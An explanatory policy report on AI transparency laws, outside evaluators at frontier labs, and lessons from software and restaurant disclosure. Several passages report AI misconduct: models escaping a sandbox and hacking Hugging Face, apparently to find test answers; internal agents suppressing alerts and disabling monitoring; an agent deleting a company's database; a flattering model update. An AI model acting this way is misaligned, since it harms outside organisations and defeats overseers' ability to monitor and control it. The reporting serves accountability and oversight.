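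Writing a good paper takes researchers weeks that they could spend on the next model's problems, and much useful safety engineering isn't original enough for a journal. In these cases researchers may still have done the work, but competition has left them without the time to write it up.

None of these reasons justifies keeping everything secret from everyone. A company can hide how a jailbreak works while publishing how many jailbreaks its testers found and how long it took to find them. It can also show inspectors a document that it doesn't publish.

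Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, apply this approach to models that companies use for their own research. They recommend that companies publish short summaries of what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards are in place and who has access. Regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details, and the company could delay publishing information that reveals its plans. For example, news that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research might pressure rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues admit that summaries can't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it finds, but they argue that a company is better off learning about a dangerous practice early.

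### An outside check on Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has had more access to Anthropic than most outsiders. Its work there shows that a trusted intermediary can tell readers more about a closed company's models, though they still have to take some of it on faith.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported that the company's models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. A reader could roughly check part of this figure by comparing released models on public benchmarks. METR could also see the scores of unreleased models, which were not public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that with those scores included, the figure on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though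 the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It thought that about 80% of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very unsure of that number.

METR also compared a public statement with the private evidence behind it. Anthropic said in a risk report published in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from other numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

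The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It also found that these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a conclusion no outsider could have reached from the public version alone.

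Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but the public can't judge whether they justify each redaction. METR has conceded that people have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

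That judgement deserves some trust, because METR doesn't always agree with Anthropic. METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier report justified on balance. But in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and asked questions that were too coarse. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates* (2026).

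Critics question METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free use of their models. METR also needs their permission to evaluate those models again. An evaluator that embarrassed a company too often could lose its access, even if nobody threatened to remove it.

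### Evaluators who work inside the company

Six days after Amodei promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years and Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly. Anthropic said that in the long term the money should come from governments or a shared fund.

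On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes such evaluators independent. They said AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay should not depend on what it finds. The letter does not rule out payment by the company being evaluated. But an evaluator with a billion-dollar programme to protect has a reason to stay on good terms with its client, even if no single payment depends on a good result.

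A team from METR, an outside evaluator, started working at Anthropic in October. Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally protected information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

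These terms could have been more restrictive. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's other partners still have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR and Accenture, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners.

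OpenAI had promised evaluators the same access as Anthropic, but the agreements it signed on November 16 offer less. thezvi sets out the terms for the four organisations involved:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
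| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Narrower than the study METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

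The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work, and the company limits whom they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said these limits make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants to. Being fired may have biased them, but they had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach and knew how such arrangements operate. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House's voluntary accord, but it did not mention Altman's earlier and broader promise.

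The agreements still give outsiders more access than they had before. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, compared with the three days it had to test GPT-6 Astra. Apollo will see training data, unreleased models and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

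None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and neither company has given an evaluator the power to stop a release. Transluce and OpenAI plan to run a second study for about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That could help outsiders learn about overridden warnings, like those about the GPT-4o update, before users discover the fault.

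## Whether AI transparency laws have changed release decisions

Like the evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, a transparency requirement can't block a launch by itself. Its effect depends on how the company and the people who read its disclosures respond. By early December 2026, no company was publicly known to have delayed, restricted or cancelled a model because of a disclosure duty. The US government held up models from two companies in June, but it used export controls and a direct instruction rather than a disclosure rule. The lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that transparency laws haven't changed release decisions, because the main American law had been in force for 11 months and companies often don't explain their release dates.

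### What companies must publish

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

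The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside testers, and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself.

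The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it launches a new frontier model. Some of the contents are trivial, such as the company's website and the languages the model supports. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why.

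The risks in question involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a biological, nuclear or similar weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. The flattering GPT-4o update and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would fall far outside this definition, as would most faults that buyers can't see at purchase.

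New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no launch in 2026 had to comply with it. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an earlier version required developers to test a model before deployment for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but did not specify how much risk was unreasonable. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes the final version, from March 2026, as borrowing California's language on frameworks and transparency reports, and lists no such testing requirement.

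The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. There are some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

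| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main public document at launch | Report on the model and its risk assessments | Much the same report | Summary of training data |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
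| Fixed test that a model must pass | None | None | None |

Under the European duty to reduce risks, companies must do more than describe, though they can still argue that they have done enough. None of these laws requires an explanation of why a trained network produces its outputs. The European documentation requirement comes closest because it covers design choices and training methods, but a developer could describe both in full without knowing why, for example, its agent deleted a file.

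### From a document to a decision

A disclosure duty could still change a launch indirectly. To write the report, staff must finish the risk assessments and show executives the results. If the results are bad, the company can fix the model, publish the results or mislead the public, but SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Publishing bad results invites criticism that may drive customers away, and a company that foresees this may delay the release.

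The law also requires large developers to let staff who assess the risk of serious incidents report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law anonymously inside the company. The developer must update those who report every month and share the reports with its directors every quarter. A tester with doubts about a model, as some had about GPT-4o, could use this channel to report a catastrophic risk, but not to report flattery. Because the directors receive the reports quarterly, a concern could easily reach them after the model has launched.

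The fines alone are unlikely to delay a profitable model. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. In the earlier illustration, a new model brought in an extra $260 million a week, so a week's delay would cost as much as 260 of those fines. European fines could matter more. A fine of 3% of OpenAI's reported annual revenue of $25 billion would be $750 million.

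Disclosure duties may therefore affect release decisions mainly through the work of preparing the documents, and through lawsuits and criticism that cost companies more than the fine. There is some evidence on both, and the evidence on preparation comes from the dates of system cards.

### System cards before and after the law

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later. If SB 53 had been in force and covered those models, both companies would have had to publish their reports by launch day or risk a penalty.

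Companies published later system cards more promptly. OpenAI released one with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Anthropic published one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June. But both companies had usually published cards at launch before the law took effect, so their 2026 cards are weak evidence of its influence. xAI and Google, which had been late with earlier cards, had also improved before the law took effect. In November 2025, xAI published a card with Grok 4.1 and Google published one with Gemini 3 Pro.

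California's governor had signed SB 53 that September, and the European duties had begun in August. The companies may have been preparing for these laws or responding to criticism over the earlier models. The dates fit either explanation, and they don't show that either company held a model back until its card was ready.

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is the strongest reason to doubt that the law drives the publication of system cards. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that to train, and many took far fewer, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If Kaplan counted later training, as the law does, SB 53 did not require a transparency report for most of them. Anthropic still published detailed cards for models as small as Haiku 5.5, so it evidently had other reasons, such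 as its reputation, its customers' expectations or its own policy.

This also means the law covers fewer models than its name suggests, and better training methods could let even more powerful models fall below the threshold. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and suggested that one based on abilities might eventually make more sense. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

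The published record is less useful for judging whether companies' disclosures are complete. A long model card can still omit an important test, and the latest transparency index covers models from before SB 53. The law requires only summaries of the assessments that a company's own framework calls for, so a company that commits to fewer assessments has fewer to summarise.

### A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

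The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. Sam Altman said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was OpenAI's first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The group said that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them.

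OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the new system card. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy but had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and on the judgement of its staff, including the Safety Advisory Group.

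Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI might have violated SB 53 even if it acted in good faith. The law excuses a misleading statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but this excuse doesn't cover the separate violation of failing to follow the framework. A court would probably have to decide what the framework required and whether the model was autonomous enough to trigger the requirement. The second question would be hard to answer with tests that OpenAI itself considers imperfect.

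No court has done so. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no action under SB 53 over this model appears to have become public since.

Disclosure helped the critics here because they could compare a published framework with a published system card. But they could do this only after the model was out, since the law lets a company publish its report on launch day. Criticism at that point is more likely to affect the next model than the current one. OpenAI defended its reading of the rule, and there is no sign that it changed the release.

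Making promises enforceable may also encourage companies to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that at minimum the law requires a company to have a safety plan of its choice, "changing it as needed". A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. But the company blamed competition, and OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025. The law may have added to the pressure, but nothing published shows that it did.

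### The breach that OpenAI did not have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were in an isolated environment whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to their test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

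SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four categories of incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to produce it does not count.

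KQED concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, partly because it happened during a safety evaluation. The exception for evaluations may not cover this test, since OpenAI designed it to measure hacking, not deception of the company. Even then, California would have had to show both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe.

The public would have learned little from a report, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised and combined information.

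OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. A month later, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, writes that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, and it wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

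These changes would close a gap. They would also cost OpenAI less than its rivals if it had already started such monitoring after the breach. A common rule would stop a less careful company from gaining an advantage, which fits the view that competition makes it hard for one company to act alone. As reported, however, the proposal would not require a model to pass a test before release.

The breach slowed OpenAI's training and releases. The company might have slowed down even if the breach had stayed private, because its models had escaped from its network and could do so again. Publicity probably added to the pressure, but that publicity began with the victim's announcement, and SB 53 played no part in it.

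CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI companies often revealed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean towards transparency when it was unsure how much an incident mattered.

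### A lawsuit under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on November 16. His office had first served the company with a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California's laws.

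The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both legal grounds are much broader than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged conduct, which could cost far more than SB 53's fines.

The case shows how published information can create legal risk. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's own admission in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

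A company could respond to such a suit by making its models safer or by publishing less. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. If the most open company is the easiest to sue, companies have less reason to disclose voluntarily. A law can reduce this disincentive by requiring every company to disclose the same things, but SB 53 did not clearly require either of the disclosures that Bonta cited. It is too early to know whether the suit will affect a release.

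There is even less evidence that developers have lost customers because of something in a transparency report. No frontier developer appears to have published figures showing such losses.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required companies to publish audits of AI for longer. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers choose people to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. An employer can keep using a tool that does badly in the audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

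In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18 of them, or about 5%. Only 13 had posted the notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell whether the others had broken the law, because some may not use such software, and employers that do use it decide for themselves whether it plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply.

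Enforcement was weak too. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

SB 53 covers far fewer companies, and reporters and safety groups watch them closely, so mass non-compliance is less likely. But under both laws, outsiders can't tell why a document is missing. If a frontier developer releases a model without a transparency report, the public usually can't see whether the developer broke the law or didn't need to publish one because it trained the model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

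### The case for "trust but verify"

Defenders of SB 53 would not judge it mainly by how many launches it has stopped. After California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts to advise on AI policy. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would publish information about their models and safety practices, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and reports of harmful incidents would help to check it. The report argued that the state should start generating evidence so that it could make better laws later, but it did not endorse a particular bill.

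*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers, extends the argument to the period after SB 53 passed. Governments that regulate early may lock in the wrong policy, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to disclose evidence lets governments learn without deciding everything in advance. By this standard, a law could succeed in its first year without changing any release if it produced information that officials could use.

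The argument is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, since a fixed test written in 2024 might have missed the hacking abilities that became the main concern in 2026. SB 53 has also inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, which could give regulators more information to compare.

California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. SB 53 leaves out the vetoed bill's outside audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, says that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint and the Hugging Face case both fit that prediction.

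The Carnegie report also accepts that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The report is not a fully independent check on the earlier one, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first and helped write the second before joining Anthropic. People with this experience may understand the law better than anyone, but they also have an interest in its success.

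Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He predicted that outside audits could return under the next governor. Ten months later, there is still little evidence to judge the law by, partly because the state has not yet published its annual summaries of what it has learned.

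### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) are less confident that disclosure leads to better decisions. They study laws on training data, including the European data summary and California's AB 2013, and find three gaps between what such laws require and what they are meant to achieve.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data includes copyrighted material. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book can't find out from a general statement that the data includes copyrighted books. She would need access to the data, or a way to submit her book and get a yes or no.

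Transparency laws are hard to enforce when nobody can check what a company discloses. A model can memorise a passage without reproducing it, so an outsider can't work out everything in the training data by asking the model questions. It is also easier to confirm that a company used the data it listed than to show that the list is complete. System cards have the same weakness, since readers can't see which tests a company left out.

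The impact gap occurs when a company complies with a disclosure law but nothing else changes. Shen and colleagues cite research finding that most people neither understand nor use the information disclosed under these laws.

Shen and colleagues did not study SB 53, but their categories fit much of its first year. The Hugging Face breach was a serious warning, but the reporting rule probably did not cover it, which is a specification gap. The lack of systematic verification is an enforcement gap. An impact gap is also plausible, but 11 months with no publicly known change to a release can't establish one. Shen and colleagues recommend either more revealing disclosures or technical methods that let outsiders verify a claim without seeing the company's secrets.

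More revealing disclosures meet strong resistance. On December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued to block it. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

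AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" of the training data, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*, but it lists details such as the sources, approximate size and ownership of each dataset. xAI's objection supports the economic argument that disclosure harms a company mainly through what rivals learn from it. It also helps explain why SB 53 calls for summaries and allows redactions. A law that required the information outsiders need most would probably face more lawsuits like xAI's.

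### Auditors, with or without standards

The next round of rules relies more on outside checks. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump committing their companies to "robust internal controls". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the commitments as voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

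The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can start by learning how a company works, but without a standard it can't judge whether the controls are good enough. A company could also prefer an auditor it expects to be lenient. The accord is not a legal transparency requirement, and it came too late to explain why companies delayed or stopped releases earlier in the year.

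Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a legal requirement for frontier developers to publish regular reports on their overall risks and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of those reports. The reviews would add a public check on a company's reasoning that SB 53 lacks. If they were frequent enough, an evaluator could also question a risk assessment before the next model came out.

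New York is building a larger regulator than California's. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will receive the companies' reports and can issue further rules on disclosure. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

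An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 will require independent audits of safety compliance. Auditors with access to internal records could check whether a company had followed its framework, which could address disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the company would still write much of the framework, so it could pass the audit without being able to explain its model's behaviour.

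## What disclosure rules have done in other industries

California's AI disclosure law has been in force for less than a year, so there is little evidence of its effects yet. Researchers have had decades to study disclosure in software, restaurants and hospitals. They found that publishing information about quality often changes what sellers do, but the change doesn't always help the people the rule was meant to protect.

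### Why software companies release early

Software is the closest case to AI, because a company can repair a program after selling it. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on patches that fix it afterwards. Waiting lets the company remove more bugs but delays sales.

Whether a company should fix a fault before launch depends on what a later repair would cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carmaker and a software company each find a fault just before launch, and that fixing it first would cost either of them $5 million in lost sales. If the carmaker sells 100,000 cars anyway and then recalls them at $200 each, it pays $20 million, so it should wait. The software company pays $1 million to write a patch and almost nothing to send it out, whether it has 100,000 customers or 10 million,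 so it should launch. A bigger market gives it more reason to launch early, because the fixed cost of the patch is spread over more sales. A company that has already invested in patching can also afford to release sooner.

Early release isn't necessarily bad for customers. In the model, a monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Customers go without the program while they wait, and the monopolist has little reason to take all of that loss into account. When two companies compete, the one whose product customers value more releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but spends more on patches. The 2006 journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later* adds that a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a maker of physical goods with similar costs, and supports it better afterwards.

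Competition can therefore bring forward a faulty release and still leave customers better off, a possibility often missing from the crowding-out argument. But somebody has to notice the fault and fix it before it does damage. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days of launching the flattering version. A patch to the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would have come too late for the car rental firms that depended on the database.

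Frontier developers mostly sell access to models that run on their own machines, as sellers of online software do. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) studies that arrangement. In its model, an online seller releases earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller share of them than a seller whose customers run the program themselves, even though it bears more of the cost of defects. It also makes a larger profit. The number of defects that remain may still be lower than the socially efficient number. This result is theoretical, but it gives reason to doubt that making AI companies pay more for failures would be enough to delay their launches.

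### When a security flaw becomes public

Disclosure in software usually concerns a single security flaw. Someone outside the company finds it and can tell either the company alone or the public. Publishing the flaw warns customers but also alerts attackers, which puts pressure on the company to release a patch.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) estimated the effect of disclosing software flaws on how quickly companies patch them. It used records from the security website SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a centre that receives reports of flaws and passes them to software companies. Disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source developers were quicker than closed-source companies. The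 2010 journal version reached the same main conclusion.

However, people don't choose at random which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the researchers' available data from 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The post suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that companies fix those first.

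The post fits a statistical model and concludes that patches took about 35% longer when disclosure was private. This conclusion seems backwards, because in this kind of model a positive effect means that patches arrive sooner, and the average effect the post calculates for private disclosure is positive. The post also calls the model's fit very poor, so it is weak evidence for either side. But the selection problem it identifies is real, and the 29-day estimate depends on how well the researchers allowed for that problem.

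Companies also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. The researchers think this may reflect CERT/CC's closer contacts with companies and the value of its analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute played a similar part when it found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards and OpenAI changed them.

An AI company may find it harder than a software company to fix a fault that outsiders report. Programmers who learn of a security hole can usually find the faulty lines of code and rewrite them. A model has no such lines, so its developer may block one jailbreak and leave similar ones open. Interpretability could make disclosure more effective by helping the developer find the cause of a reported fault.

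### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results. From January 16, 1998, inspectors issued a card after every visit: A for a score of 90 to 100, B for 80 to 89, C for 70 to 79, and the score itself for anything lower.

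Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that requiring restaurants to display grade cards raised their inspection scores by 4.4 points, or about 5%. Every restaurant inspected after the cards were introduced received one, so there was no ungraded group for comparison over the same period. The estimate comes mainly from comparing scores before and after the change, adjusted for two revisions of the scoring rules.

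The comparison for revenue was stronger. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card could serve as a control group. Sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants showed that, before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Compulsory display then changed revenue as follows:

| Grade | Change in revenue |
|---|---|
| A | 5.7% increase |
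| B | 0.7% increase |
| C | 1% decrease |

For a restaurant with average revenue of about $260,000 a year, the gain from displaying an A was almost $15,000.

Some cities in the county let restaurants decide whether to display their cards. Scores there rose by 3.25 points, nearly as much as where display was mandatory, roughly as the unravelling argument predicts. But owners may have been preparing for display to become mandatory, so Jin and Leslie don't treat this as strong evidence for unravelling.

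Revenue in those cities also did not differ detectably between grades. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers thought display was compulsory everywhere and took a missing card to mean that the inspector hadn't come yet. A restaurant with a B could therefore hide it and lose little revenue. Similarly, when a frontier developer publishes no transparency report, people can assume that it falls below California's size threshold.

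The grades changed the inspectors' behaviour too. Before 1998, the distribution of scores was smooth. Afterwards it had a spike at 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Some restaurants may have aimed for that score, but Jin and Leslie find it more plausible that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Because higher scores alone did not prove that kitchens were cleaner, Jin and Leslie turned to hospital records.

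### A salmonella outbreak and a disputed result

In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles but rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive illnesses in Los Angeles rose by 2.9%, so the fall was not due to people there going to hospital less in general. Using monthly records from 1995 to 1999 and both comparison groups, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory restaurant hygiene grades reduced food-related admissions by 20%.

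Restaurant grading became one of the best-known successes of disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted it since then, and that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the debates identified.

Ho and colleagues reproduced the result, then collected hospital records going back to 1983 and reports of salmonella going back to 1964. The longer records revealed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade restaurants, but its salmonella rate followed almost the same path:

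| Year | Los Angeles, cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
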